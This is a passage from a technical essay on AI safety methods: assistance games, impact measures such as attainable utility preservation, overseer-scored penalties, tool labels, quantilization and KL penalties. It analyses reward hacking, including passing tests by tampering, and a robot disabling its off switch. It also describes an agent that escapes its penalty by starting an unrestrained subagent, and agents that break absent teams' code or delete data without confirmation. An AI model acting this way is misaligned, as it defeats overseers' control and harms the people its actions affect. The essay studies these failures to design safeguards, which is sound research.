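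This raised the success rate by an average of 192 percent over a fine-tuned baseline on 554 programming problems, with a language model playing the user. In a study with 18 people, 78 percent preferred the new assistant to an untrained model that could suggest up to 20 tokens at a time. Participants accepted 8.1 percent of the new assistant's suggestions, compared with 6.2 percent of the untrained model's, and deleted less of what they had accepted. Some of this may reflect a preference for brevity, because the untrained model made 60 percent more suggestions and they were nearly twice as long.

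The method avoids both the computational obstacle and the need for a prior over goals. Ellis and colleagues describe empowerment as a special case of assistance games, but it reuses only part of the original idea. It leaves out the mechanism that was supposed to make assistance games safe, since the assistant has no beliefs about the goal for a correction to change. It also treats predictable text as unimportant. A command that deletes last year's records may be entirely predictable in context, but the user might still want to make that decision personally.

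Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, keep the beliefs and look for games in which they are easy to handle. In their example, a human and a robot take turns to build one of two four-block shapes. Two blocks are already in place. For shape A the human's next block has to go at the side, while for shape B it can go at the side or on top. Suppose the robot starts with a 25 percent belief in A, and the human, who wants A, places a block at the side. A robot using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning reasons that someone who wanted B would have done this half the time, so its belief in A becomes

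0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.4

The robot still assigns B a higher probability, and it completes B. No move by the human would have prevented this, however rational the robot assumed her to be.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot assumes that the human anticipates how it will interpret her move. It reasons that someone who wanted B would have put the block on top, which could only mean B, so a block at the side must mean A. They prove that in a certain class of games this reasoning lets the robot identify the goal in one step, so it no longer has to plan over all its possible future beliefs. The robot also becomes easier to correct, because the human can get either shape whatever the robot believed at first. This answers the computational objection for that class of games and removes one cause of overconfidence. But both shapes were on the robot's list from the start, and a human who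 wanted a third shape still couldn't get it.

### What training selects

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, considers assistance games a good framework but does not work on them, and faster algorithms would not remove his reason. He expects advanced AI to come from scaled-up deep learning, which in effect searches for a program that performs well in training. The intelligence is in the program it finds, so the safety argument applies only if that program is itself uncertain about what people want and learns from what they do. But training checks only how the program behaves on the training examples, and many programs that reason quite differently behave the same way on them.

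One program might ask before deleting files because it is unsure what the user wants. Another might ask because asking about deletions earned high scores in training. The two could behave identically until the user is away and the task calls for something drastic that never came up in training, such as cancelling a contract. According to Shah, trying to ensure that training produces the first program leads back to the problems other alignment researchers already work on. He would be more enthusiastic about assistance games if advanced AI seemed likely to come from explicit planning or search.

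AssistanceZero does not answer Shah, even though it has a separate output for the goal and a search that uses it. When Laidlaw and colleagues switched the search off, so that the network chose actions directly, the assistant did just as well. The assistant can therefore run with less compute, but the explicit planning was only needed during training, and what remains is a learned program of the kind Shah describes. The original mechanism has returned in training, but the safety argument depends on it being there when the system acts.

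Shah's objection is unproven, and it would be much weaker if researchers could tell how a trained network reaches its decisions. Until then, they could use the off-switch game as a partial test. They could give a language model many versions of the game, varying how strong the evidence for the plan is and how often the human makes mistakes, and check whether the model defers when 1 − p is greater than e and acts otherwise. A model that always deferred might be safe for some other reason, but it would not be reasoning as the theory requires. If the model followed the rule, it might be reasoning that way, or it might have learned the right answers from published discussions of the game.

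## Impact measures: penalising side effects

Assistance games are designed to get a machine to learn the right goal, whereas impact measures are designed for a machine whose goal is expected to be slightly wrong. A cleaning robot whose reward depends only on speed has no reason to steer around a vase, and nobody can list everything in a house that it should leave alone. Turner hoped that a roughly correct description of the task, combined with a penalty for anything that was obviously a "big deal", would get useful work out of a system without serious damage. The designer would not have to mention vases, but would need a formula for the size of an action's impact.

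### Which states are still within reach

One could simply count how many things have changed, but then moving a chair is as bad as breaking a vase. Relative reachability, which Krakovna and her colleagues proposed in 2018, penalises changes that the agent cannot reverse. The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x, y) = γᴺ

where N is the number of steps on the fastest route from x to y, and γ is at most 1. If there is no route, the reachability is 0. The penalty compares the current state s with a baseline state b, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing:

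penalty = the average, over all states y, of max(R(b, y) − R(s, y), 0)

Suppose a robot can stand on the left or right of a room that contains a vase, whole or broken. That makes four states. With γ = 1 and a whole vase, the robot can reach all four. Once it breaks the vase it can reach only two, so the penalty is 2/4 = 0.5. Crossing the room adds no penalty, because the robot can walk back.

A real house has too many possible states for any computer to list. They would also all count equally, so a state with a speck of dust in its original place would matter as much as one with an unbroken vase. Most of the states the robot made unreachable would be trivial ones like the first.

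### What else the agent could achieve

Turner based his measure on goals instead of states. A bomb that explodes in an empty desert moves a lot of sand, but nobody minds, because it doesn't affect anyone's ability to get what they want. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) applies this idea to the agent's own abilities. The designer gives the agent some auxiliary goals, which can be random, and penalises actions that change how well it could pursue them. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, describe the method with a formula equivalent to

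R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)| / ΣQᵢ(s, no-op)

R is the ordinary reward. Qᵢ(s, a) is the action value for auxiliary goal i, which measures how well the agent could do at that goal after taking action a in state s. The no-op is doing nothing for one step. Dividing by the second sum keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

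Suppose a robot has two auxiliary goals and could score 8 on each if it did nothing. A shortcut worth 10 on its main task breaks a vase and lowers one of these scores to 4. A detour worth 9 leaves both scores at 8.

- shortcut: 10 − λ · 4/16 = 10 − 0.25λ
- detour: 9 − λ · 0/16 = 9

The robot chooses the detour once λ exceeds 4. But almost every useful action changes something. If the detour changed the two scores by 0.8 in total, its scaled penalty would be 0.05, and with λ above 180 the robot would do nothing.

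AUP penalises gains in the robot's ability to achieve its auxiliary goals as well as losses. Suppose an operator is about to switch the robot off. The robot can score only 1 on each auxiliary goal if it does nothing, but 8 on each if it first disables the switch. The scaled penalty for disabling the switch is 14/2 = 7, so with λ = 4 the robot loses 28 points. A measure that counted only losses would give a penalty of 0. Money, passwords and computing power also help with almost any goal, so AUP penalises an agent for acquiring them even if its designer never thought to forbid it.

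The penalty covers only what the agent itself could achieve, and Stuart Armstrong described a way to exploit this. An agent could build a second agent to pursue its goal without restraint, then limit its own abilities so that its attainable utilities stay the same. This was once a theoretical worry, but many current systems can start other agents with a single command.

### The choice of baseline

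Both measures compare the agent's situation with some alternative, and each obvious choice of alternative goes wrong somewhere.

If the baseline is the state of the world when the agent started, the agent has a reason to block changes that people make. For example, eating lunch irreversibly changes the kitchen, so a robot could reduce its penalty by taking the plate away before the person eats.

One could instead compare the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had never acted. The robot then has no reason to protect the lunch, because the person would have eaten it anyway. But it does have a reason to undo its own good work. Suppose it earns 10 points for taking a vase off a conveyor belt just before the vase falls off the end. If the robot had not acted, the vase would have smashed, and a goal that needs a vase would be worth 0 instead of 8. The robot can collect its 10 points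 and then remove this difference by putting the vase back on the belt and letting it smash.

AUP compares each action with a no-op, which means doing nothing at that moment. Once the vase is safe, doing nothing leaves it safe, so putting it back on the belt incurs a penalty. This comparison works less well for delayed effects. Suppose a robot opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the robot closes the door behind it. Once the door is open, doing nothing also leads to a broken vase, so the robot incurs no further penalty for walking away.

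We want the robot to close the door it opened but not to reverse the rescue. Both are effects of its own actions, but people want the rescue to last and don't want the door left open. A baseline doesn't include that preference unless someone adds it.

### SafeLife

Turner first tested AUP in small grid worlds. The agent had to reach a goal without, for example, getting a crate permanently stuck in a corner, bumping into a person or disabling its off switch. These worlds are small enough for a computer to calculate every Q-value.

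In 2020 Turner and two colleagues moved their experiments to SafeLife, a set of much larger puzzles built on Conway's Game of Life. Cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours, so one careless move can destroy a whole pattern. In one task, the agent earned reward for destroying red dots and finishing the level. The levels also contained fragile green patterns, which did not affect the reward.

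The researchers used a single auxiliary goal. They trained a neural network to compress pictures of the levels into one number, which served as the auxiliary reward, and another network learned the Q-values. Although this goal was arbitrary and meaningless to people, preserving the ability to pursue it was enough to make the agent avoid many of the green patterns while still completing its task, with modestly less reward. That is a surprisingly good result, but the agent was tested in a world of coloured cells, and the researchers already knew which side effects to look for.

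### The objections of 2019

Many alignment researchers had already decided that impact measures would not help much. In 2019 an evaluator recommended a grant for Turner but wrote that work on his topic was "very unlikely to result in much concrete progress" on the core problems. Turner asked on a forum why people thought so, and said he would not argue back.

The commenter Vaniver replied that splitting a hard problem into independent parts is a good way to attack it, but that impact is not independent of the rest of alignment. A penalty for all side effects also suppresses good ones, and it is hard to say where an action's intended consequences end and its side effects begin.

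Vaniver added that the penalty does not protect against a bad enough goal. If the designer of the vase robot mistakenly values the shortcut at 1,000 instead of 10, the robot takes the detour only when λ exceeds 3,964. With λ that high, the robot would skip an errand worth 9 even if its scaled penalty were only 0.01, because multiplying that by λ subtracts almost 40 points. To choose λ well, the designer would need to know roughly how wrong the goal is.

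Shah described a tension between three things that people wanted from an impact measure:

- independence from human values, so that it still works if we fail to specify those values
- safety, meaning that it prevents every catastrophe
- usefulness, meaning that the system can still do its job

Shah thought researchers were aiming for impact measures that prevent damage without relying on human values, and had little to say about keeping the AI useful. With a very large penalty weight λ, the vase robot needs no knowledge of human values and does no damage, but it stands still. A smaller λ lets it work, but then the penalty for some harmful actions will be smaller than the reward. Exempting the changes people want would require a description of what they want. Shah expected these goals to conflict but did not prove that they must, so his argument does not show that impact measures fail in principle.

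It is even harder to build an impact measure that doesn't depend on values outside a grid world. Daniel Filan pointed out that running any useful computer slightly changes the weather and the times at which people do things, and therefore eventually which children are born. By a neutral physical standard, every action has enormous effects. People ignore most of them because they can't predict them or don't care, but the designer of an impact measure has to decide explicitly which ones to leave out.

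Krakovna had similar worries, and expected random auxiliary goals in the real world to depend mostly on things like the positions of air molecules. She responded by relaxing the first of Shah's requirements, so that a measure could draw on human values as long as it was easier to build than a full account of them. This is a sensible standard, but it gives up some of the original appeal of impact measures, which was that they might still work when attempts to specify values had failed.

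Paul Christiano questioned the relevance of impact measures. He expected AI to make the world change faster and faster, until people had little idea what was going on and depended on AI to get anything done. They would then want AI systems to help design agreements and improve institutions, which would require the systems to have a large impact. Limiting each system's impact would not prevent a gradual loss of control and could hinder these remedies. He thought low impact would matter most if everyone had agreed not to transform the world and the remaining danger was doing so by accident, a situation he considered unlikely.

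Turner listed competition among his reasons for pessimism. Developers would be under pressure to lower λ, and the first to lower it too far could cause the catastrophe that the others had avoided. For much the same reason, Demski disliked the idea of a dial that trades safety against capability. He also noted that an agent with an impact penalty still optimises at full strength, so it will tend to find harmful plans that the penalty misses. He preferred to limit the optimisation itself, as quantilizers do.

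Some researchers defended impact measures. *Four ways an impact measure could help alignment* raises the worry that training might accidentally produce an optimiser with its own goal, which a limit on impact could make less dangerous. *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification* is pessimistic about using impact measures to solve alignment directly, but suggests that understanding impact better could help people inspect a model, perhaps by separating its method of optimising, which should favour no particular values, from its objective and checking each part. Both defences would need a measure that works inside a trained network, and measuring impact there is much harder than scoring moves on a grid.

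### Why the researchers moved on

In 2022, Turner looked back on his doctorate and wrote that he should have stopped working on impact measures much earlier. He was still pleased with the SafeLife result, but called AUP "pointless for AGI alignment". Krakovna agreed in a reply that impact measures were not very useful for alignment, apart from clearing up confusion, and said she had moved on too.

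In 2024 Turner added that AI had developed differently than he had imagined. A robot that runs on a language model would probably understand that someone who wants a clean room does not want broken vases. It might still break one by failing to predict what its arm would do. AUP would not prevent this, because its penalty depends on the same predictions.

He did see one possible use for AUP. A language model with an extra output for estimating action values might use it to recognise drastic actions and check with a person first. He added that the model might also check in if simply asked to.

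### Scores instead of Q-values

Using AUP's formula exactly requires knowing how well the agent could do at every auxiliary goal if it pursued that goal perfectly. This means solving a separate reinforcement learning problem for each goal, which is infeasible for an agent that browses the web or edits code. But a language model can score an action from a written description in seconds.

Overman and Bayati therefore replace the Q-values with scores from any source, such as smaller language models. They call these sources overseers. If qᵢ(s, a) is overseer i's score for an action and a₀ is a cautious baseline action, the penalty is

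Δ(s, a) = Σ|qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

The system chooses the action with the highest U(s, a) − λ · Δ(s, a), where U is the main agent's estimate of how good the action is. For example, suppose a character in a game can steal a purse, which the agent values at 8, or walk past, which it values at 5. If the overseers' scores for the two actions differ by 12 in total, the character walks past when λ is greater than (8 − 5)/12 = 0.25.

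Overman and Bayati also have an answer to the question of how to set λ. The operator picks an acceptable rate of violations, α, and the system adjusts λ after every action:

new λ = old λ + η · (loss − α)

The loss is 1 for a violation and 0 for a harmless action, and η is the step size. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.1, each violation raises λ by 0.09 and each harmless action lowers it by 0.01. These changes balance when one action in ten is a violation.

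The guarantee follows from adding up the changes. After T actions,

average loss = α + (final λ − initial λ) / (η · T)

If λ gets high enough, the penalty outweighs every possible gain and the system always chooses the baseline action. The baseline is harmless by assumption, so λ then falls. Since λ can't keep rising, the last term shrinks towards zero as T grows. If the system becomes fully cautious at λ = 1 and starts from 0, the average loss can exceed the target by at most 0.11 after 100 actions and about 0.001 after 10,000. These limits hold even if an adversary chooses the situations.

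The argument requires a harmless baseline action, a way to detect violations, and overseers that can tell harmful actions from the baseline. If a harmful action is worth 3 more to the agent than the baseline, but the overseers' scores for the two differ by only 0.1 in total, the penalty weight λ has to reach 30 to stop it. At that weight, the system will also refuse most other actions.

They tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games in which players can often get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, acted as overseers for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. These games have no option to do nothing, so the baseline was the available action with the fewest ethical violations. The results for one game, averaged over ten runs of 100 steps, were:

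| Setting | Violation rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline action | 0.0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The violation rates are close to their targets. With a target of 15 percent, the agent earned about as much reward as with no penalty, so much of the bad behaviour in this game was not needed to earn reward. The rates count only avoidable violations, which is why the first row is exactly zero. Sonnet 4.5 also identified the violations, so the results do not show what happens when the detector and the player have different blind spots from a human judge.

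This partly solves the problem of choosing λ, which Vaniver's objection had made look hard. The operator no longer needs to know how wrong the goal is, because λ rises until violations become rare enough. But the system has to commit violations to learn how cautious to be, which is tolerable when the violation is rudeness in a game but useless when it is a disaster that can happen only once. Overman and Bayati accept that their method is not well suited to very rare catastrophes, which many supporters of impact measures had most wanted to prevent.

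### Penalising harm to people who are absent

In 2019 a household robot that broke vases was a thought experiment, but software agents now share files, and their side effects are easy to observe. Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, set up small code repositories in which each agent owns some of the files. An agent that needs a change to another agent's file is supposed to ask a reviewer. When the reviewer is unavailable, the file's owner often makes the change anyway, though nobody has told it to help and it gains nothing.

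In some of the tasks, the obvious change breaks a service that belongs to an absent team, but another change would always meet the request without breaking anything. Across four models, 43.7 percent of the favours on these tasks did harm.

Choudhury and colleagues then tried to reduce the harm. They used GPT-6-Luna for both agents and ran 200 trap tasks in each condition. In one condition they penalised favours that harmed the absent team. In two others they gave the agents feedback about earlier breakages instead. The last two columns below are calculated from the percentages they report.

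| Condition | Tasks with a favour | Share of favours that did harm | Harmful favours per 100 tasks | Harmless favours per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 77.5% | 43.9% | 34 | 43.5 |
| Penalty for harm | 70.5% | 24.1% | 17 | 53.5 |
| Feedback listing recent edits | 82.5% | 25.5% | 21 | 61.5 |
| Feedback naming the edit at fault | 87.0% | 20.7% | 18 | 69 |

The penalty halved the number of harmful favours, and harmless favours became more common, so the agents were not just helping less. But feedback about the exact cause of the harm reduced harmful favours about as much, and the agents that received it helped more often than before. The agents seem to have done harm largely because they did not know about it, and telling them is a better remedy for that than penalising them.

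The differences between the four models were also far larger than the penalty's effect on any one of them. In the main experiment, between 42.5 and 75.2 percent of the favours that Gemini-3.7-Flash did on trap tasks were harmful, depending on the warm-up tasks. For Claude-Sonnet-5.5, the figure was at most 1.4 percent without any penalty. This supports Turner's suggestion that a capable model may avoid many side effects without a special mechanism.

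A strict rule was more effective than the penalty. When Choudhury and colleagues told agents to edit only what their own task required, the agents stopped doing favours completely. However, agents that needed those favours could not finish their work while the reviewer was away. A very large λ creates the same trade-off.

This experiment penalises harmful changes rather than all changes. The safe edit and the damaging edit both alter a file, and only the absent team's tests distinguish them. Whoever wrote those tests decided which changes matter and to whom.

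### Labels for destructive tools

A cruder approach is to label each tool that an agent can use according to what it does. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, use four labels:

- pure: computes something without looking at or changing anything stored, such as turning "next Friday" into a date
- read: looks at data without changing it
- write: makes a change that someone can correct later, such as moving a meeting
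- destructive: makes a change that nobody can take back, such as deleting an event, sending an email or paying for an order

Sending an email counts as destructive, even though it only adds a message to the mailbox, because the recipients will have read it. Under simple rules based on these labels, an agent must propose any destructive action and wait for the user to confirm it, and must read current data before changing it. A program can check a record of the agent's actions against these rules without a human or language model to judge them. On one set of test tasks, the program found that an untrained 4-billion-parameter model had deleted something or sent an email 94 times without confirming with the user.

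This keeps the most defensible idea in relative reachability, that irreversible actions deserve more care. It also avoids the problem of air molecules, because a person decides once for each tool which changes count. But the labels ignore context, so deleting a temporary file gets the same label as deleting the only copy of a thesis, because both use the same tool. Two corrections can also be irreversible together if the first overwrites a document and the second overwrites its backup.

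The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, lets developers label tools as read-only or destructive. Its specification treats the labels as advice, so nothing forces an agent to respect them. Training helps only partly. Kovalenko and Redchych trained small models to ask for confirmation, and found that the models tied the habit to particular tool names and lost much of it with unfamiliar tools. Adding the labels to the tool descriptions helped only a little. It would be safer for the software that runs the tools to block destructive calls until the user approves them.

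### Measuring impact or judging value

Language models can now supply scores in place of the Q-values that AUP needed and nobody could compute. But the scores in the MACHIAVELLI experiment are value judgements from a model trained on human judgements. They rate how honest, fair or harmful an action is, not how much it changes the environment.

Overman and Bayati's formula fits such judgements awkwardly because, like AUP, it penalises differences from the baseline in both directions. Suppose the baseline is to walk past an injured stranger, which the harm overseer scores at 5, and helping the stranger scores 9. Helping then incurs a penalty of 4, the same as an action that scores 1. This makes sense if the score measures the size of a change and big changes call for caution, but much less sense if it measures goodness, since the system is then penalised for behaving unusually well.

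Counting only the drops in the score would produce an ordinary ethical filter. It might work well, but its success would not be evidence for impact measures. Impact measures were meant for situations where we have got human values wrong, and the filter would fail there because the overseers' scores would contain the same mistakes. Shared mistakes are more likely when the agent and overseer are models from the same company.

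Krakovna's relaxed standard allows a compromise, in which a language model could answer narrower questions, such as whether an action can be undone, how long that would take and who would notice. The model would still need some sense of what people care about, so that it ignores changes to air molecules, but it wouldn't have to judge whether a change is good. Researchers could check whether a model keeps its answers separate from value judgments by describing pairs of actions that are equally large and equally permanent, only one of which most people would approve of. For example, an agent might delete all the records of a charity or all the records of a fraud ring. If the model rates one deletion as a bigger change, it is judging value.

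None of these newer methods fully replaces AUP's penalty for gaining power. If an agent opens a file and finds an administrator's password, it has only read something, so its action gets one of the mildest of Kovalenko and Redchych's labels. It has broken no tests, and an overseer for honesty or fairness may see nothing wrong. AUP would penalise the same step heavily, because a password helps with almost any goal. In a version closer to the original AUP, a language model would estimate how much the action improves or reduces the agent's ability to pursue each of a varied list of goals, counting the abilities of any other agents the agent starts. Researchers could now test whether language models can make such estimates reliably, using passwords, spending limits and access rights in place of vases.

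## Quantilization: limiting how hard a system optimises

Unlike an impact measure, quantilization leaves a system's goal as it is and weakens its search for the best plan. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Jessica Taylor's proposal, gives the example of a system whose goal is to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. The plan with the highest expected profit might well cause one, but a plan picked at random from the better ones a human trader might think of probably wouldn't, and it could still make a good deal of money.

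### The best tenth

A quantilizer needs a score U for each possible action, a fraction q and a base distribution D. The base distribution gives the probability of each action under some trusted way of behaving, such as that of the human trader. The quantilizer then takes three steps:

1. It ranks the actions by U.
2. It keeps the highest-ranked actions whose probabilities under D add up to q, and discards the rest.
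3. It picks one of the actions it has kept at random, in proportion to D.

With q = 1, the quantilizer imitates the trader. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximiser limited to actions the trader might take.

If q is 0.1, the actions that survive the second step had a total probability of 0.1 and now have a total of 1, so each is ten times as likely as before. Every other action has a probability of 0. (An action on the borderline keeps part of its probability.) So for any action a, the quantilizer's probability Q(a) satisfies

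Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Let c(a) be the harm that an action does and the score leaves out, where c(a) is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a) · c(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the trader's. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 therefore does, on average, at most ten times as much unforeseen harm as the trader. This bound holds even if nobody knows what the harm is or which actions cause it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that designers can trust a class of actions this way without trusting any single action in it.

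Taylor also proved that no other method gets a higher average score without making some action more than 1/q times as likely. A quantilizer raises the average as far as possible under that limit by giving the best action all the probability it is allowed, then the second best, and so on until the probability runs out.

The designer still has to choose q. In this invented example, the trader's actions do 0.2 points of hidden harm on average:

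| q | Average score | Hidden harm, at most | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.01 | 9 | 20 | −11 |

A developer sees only the second column, which keeps improving. *Embedded Agency* warns of this situation, in which optimising harder seems to help until the system fails, possibly with no advance sign.

### What the guarantee needs

The proof assumes that the score leaves out harms but not benefits. Suppose two of the trader's rare actions have large hidden effects, one losing 1,000 points and the other gaining 1,000. If the trader takes both equally often, their hidden effects average out to zero. But if the beneficial action has a low score, the quantilizer discards it and may take the harmful one ten times as often as the trader does.

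Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that when hidden effects can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only exact imitation of the base has any guarantee. His companion post, *When to use quantilization*, argues that this assumption fits fully general, autonomous tasks, because ordinary actions can have complicated long-term effects. Quantilization's guarantee is more plausible for limited tasks in which the outcome can be much worse than the score indicates but not much better.

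The other requirement is a base distribution that a computer can sample from, in which useful actions are reasonably common and disasters are very rare. In 2016 nobody had such a distribution for even moderately general tasks.

Researchers used substitutes. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), a robot wanders at random until it has visited every state, then settles in a random state with high observed reward. If one state in 100 has a faulty reading, the threshold for high reward is 1 − √(1/100) = 0.9. The robot will probably end up in a good state if many states really have rewards that high. Wandering at random works in a small world, but it will not produce a trading plan.

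Carey used recordings of people playing. He took three simulated tasks and gave each a misleading score or an unwanted way of scoring:

- A car had to reach a finish line quickly, but its score depended on how far to the right it was.
- A hopping robot had to travel forward, but its score depended on how far it leaned.
- A pinball player could run up points by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer did not want.

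Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the flaw in all three tasks, and the quantilizers achieved more of what the designer wanted. But a network that imitated all the recordings, good and bad, did somewhat better than the quantilizers on the car and pinball tasks. Quantilization clearly improved on imitation only for the hopping robot, with q = 0.01. A shortage of examples may partly explain this. Carey had 380 pinball games, so the best 1 percent was fewer than four games.

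### Sampling from a language model

A pretrained language model removes much of this obstacle. It is a probability distribution over text that covers a very wide range of tasks, and developers can draw as many samples from it as they can pay for. LessWrong's *Quantilization*, a reference page last edited in December 2024, still describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. That seems out of date for short answers. A developer can draw 1,000 answers from the model, score them, and pick one at random from the best 100. No answer is then more than ten times as likely as it was under the model alone.

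Adam Jermyn's 2022 post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests another route, which is to sample from a model under a suitable condition. For example, the model could be asked to continue a text that begins by describing an exceptionally good proof. The condition does the selecting, because the model favours text that would follow such an opening. But nobody chooses q. Carey noted in *RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021) that q is then the probability of a person writing that prompt, which is usually tiny. If one text in a billion starts that way, the limit on harm is a billion times the base distribution's harm, which gives no protection.

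A much more common method is best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. An answer can be picked only if it is among the n, so its probability rises by a factor of at most n. If a disastrous answer has the highest possible score and a base probability of one in a million, best-of-10 produces it about once in 100,000 tries. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has the same upper limit.

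For the same risk, the quantilizer does slightly better than taking the best of ten samples. Its pick is on average at the 95th percentile of the base distribution, compared with the 91st for the best of ten. Best-of-n needs 19 samples to reach the 95th percentile, which raises the limit to 19 times the base probability.

So best-of-n is very nearly quantilization, and developers have used it for years. Their experience suggests that the guarantee matters less for everyday errors than for rare disasters. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a quarter of the preference labels were wrong, roughly the rate at which human raters disagree. Answers got worse once n exceeded 16. A limit of 16 times the base probability keeps a one-in-a-million bad answer rare, but it gives little protection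 when one answer in 20 is padded or confidently wrong.

### Is the KL penalty a quantilizer?

A reply to Nardo's question about abandoned ideas argued that the field had adopted quantilization by accident. The KL penalty keeps a model close to a reasonably safe base distribution, but developers added it mostly to stop outputs from turning into nonsense, not because of Taylor's work.

The resemblance is real, but the two methods limit different things. The KL divergence of a policy π from the base D is

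KL = Σ π(a) · ln(π(a) / D(a))

The KL divergence is the average, over the actions the policy takes, of the logarithm of how much more likely each action has become. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 makes every action it might take exactly ten times as likely, so its KL divergence is ln 10, or about 2.30. But another policy with the same KL divergence may make some actions far more than ten times as likely if it keeps others below that ratio.

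Take the disaster with a base probability of one in a million, and let a policy give it probability x while keeping the proportions of everything else the same. Its KL divergence is

x · ln(x / 0.000001) + (1 − x) · ln((1 − x) / 0.999999)

At x = 0.203, the first term is 2.48 and the second is −0.18, so their sum is 2.30. A policy with the same KL divergence as the quantilizer can therefore cause the disaster about 20 percent of the time, compared with the quantilizer's 0.001 percent.

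In practice, developers usually set a price for KL divergence instead of a limit. They maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, where β here is the weight of the penalty. The best policy for this objective has a simple form:

π(a) is proportional to D(a) · exp(R(a) / β)

With β = 1, if the reward model scores the disaster 10 points above everything else, the disaster's weight relative to all other answers is 0.000001 × e¹⁰, or 0.022, so it happens about 2 percent of the time. With a lead of 20 points, the relative weight is 485, and it happens 99.8 percent of the time. A quantilizer would cause it once in 100,000 tries in both cases, because it uses only which answers score higher, not by how much.

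The claim of accidental adoption holds up much better when the reward is pass or fail, as in training on problems whose answers a program can check. Let P be the share of the base model's answers that pass. In the formula above, a passing answer becomes likelier by a factor of

exp(1/β) / (P · exp(1/β) + 1 − P)

However small β is, this never exceeds 1/P. If the base model solves a problem 5 percent of the time, the ideal penalised policy makes no answer more than 20 times as likely as the base model does, which is the same limit as for a quantilizer with q = 0.05. In 2019, a reader of *When to use quantilization* guessed something similar, asking whether the idea amounted to pass/fail grading.

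But P is small for hard problems. If the base model solves a task honestly once in a million attempts and passes by tampering with the test once in 100,000, about 91 percent of the passing answers are cheats. The ideal policy then cheats 91 percent of the time while staying within its limit. Thomas Kwa's 2024 post *The murderous shortcut* argues more generally that quantilizers are not enough when most of the plans that meet the specification are unsafe.

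### When errors are occasionally enormous

Kwa and two colleagues published a more damaging result about the KL penalty the same year. They considered a reward equal to the true value plus an independent error, and asked how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size grows. The error has a heavy tail if that probability falls more slowly than exponentially.

For example, suppose the error exceeds x with probability 1/x². Errors above 1 million then occur once in a trillion outputs. A policy that produces such outputs one time in a thousand, and otherwise behaves like the base model, has a KL divergence of only

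0.001 · ln(0.001 / 10⁻¹²) + 0.999 · ln(0.999) ≈ 0.02

Yet its average reward has risen by about 2,000, because errors above 1 million average 2 million. The penalty would need a weight of around 100,000 to outweigh this gain. The policy is no better than the base model at anything people care about, since 99.9 percent of its behaviour hasn't changed and the rest is chosen for its error. Kwa and his colleagues prove that, when error is heavy-tailed, such policies can reach any average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

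If the error instead exceeds x with probability e^(−x), a one-in-a-trillion output has an error of about 28, and the same trick gains only 0.03. The penalty works with light tails like these, and relaxing it lets the policy find outputs that really are better.

Ichihara and colleagues describe a theorem that helps explain which reward errors a KL penalty protects against. A policy trained with the penalty also has the best worst-case performance when an adversary can lower the rewards within a certain budget. The adversary can lower the reward for an output with base probability p by at most β · ln(1/p). With β = 1, that is 13.8 points for a one-in-a-million output and 27.6 for a one-in-a-trillion output. The penalty therefore protects against errors that grow with the logarithm of an output's rarity, as errors with an exponential tail do, but heavy-tailed errors grow faster.

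Kwa and his colleagues also searched for extreme scores in open reward models and found results consistent with light tails. That is reassuring about today's reward models, but less so about rewards that come from the world. The stock market profits in Taylor's example are a standard case of a heavy tail.

### Other ways to measure the distance

If averaging logarithms is the problem, one could average something that reacts more strongly to large ratios. Cassidy Laidlaw, who led the work on AssistanceZero, proposed this with Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan in 2024. Their measure is the χ² (chi-squared) divergence:

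χ² = Σ D(a) · (π(a)/D(a) − 1)²

For the quantilizer with q = 0.1, the probability ratio is 10 on a tenth of the base distribution and 0 on the rest, so χ² is 0.1 × (10 − 1)² + 0.9 × (0 − 1)² = 9. A policy with the same χ² can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster to roughly 3 × √0.000001, or 0.3 percent.

| Limit on the policy | Highest probability of the disaster |
|---|---|
| Quantilizer with q = 0.1 | 0.001% |
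| Best of 10 samples | 0.001% |
| Same χ² as the quantilizer | 0.3% |
| Same KL divergence as the quantilizer | 20% |

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan also penalised differences in how often the new policy and the base policy reach each combination of state and action. The usual penalty compares the actions they choose in each state, so it can miss small changes that add up, as when a driver turns the wheel one degree more than usual at every moment and soon ends up in a ditch. The researchers proved that if the proxy reward correlates with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, limiting the difference in these frequencies guarantees a minimum level of true reward. In four realistic settings, including the training of a language model, their penalty prevented reward hacking better than the usual one.

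Their proof and Taylor's both take the base policy's behaviour as the standard. Neither helps if that standard is bad.

### A prediction of a safe person

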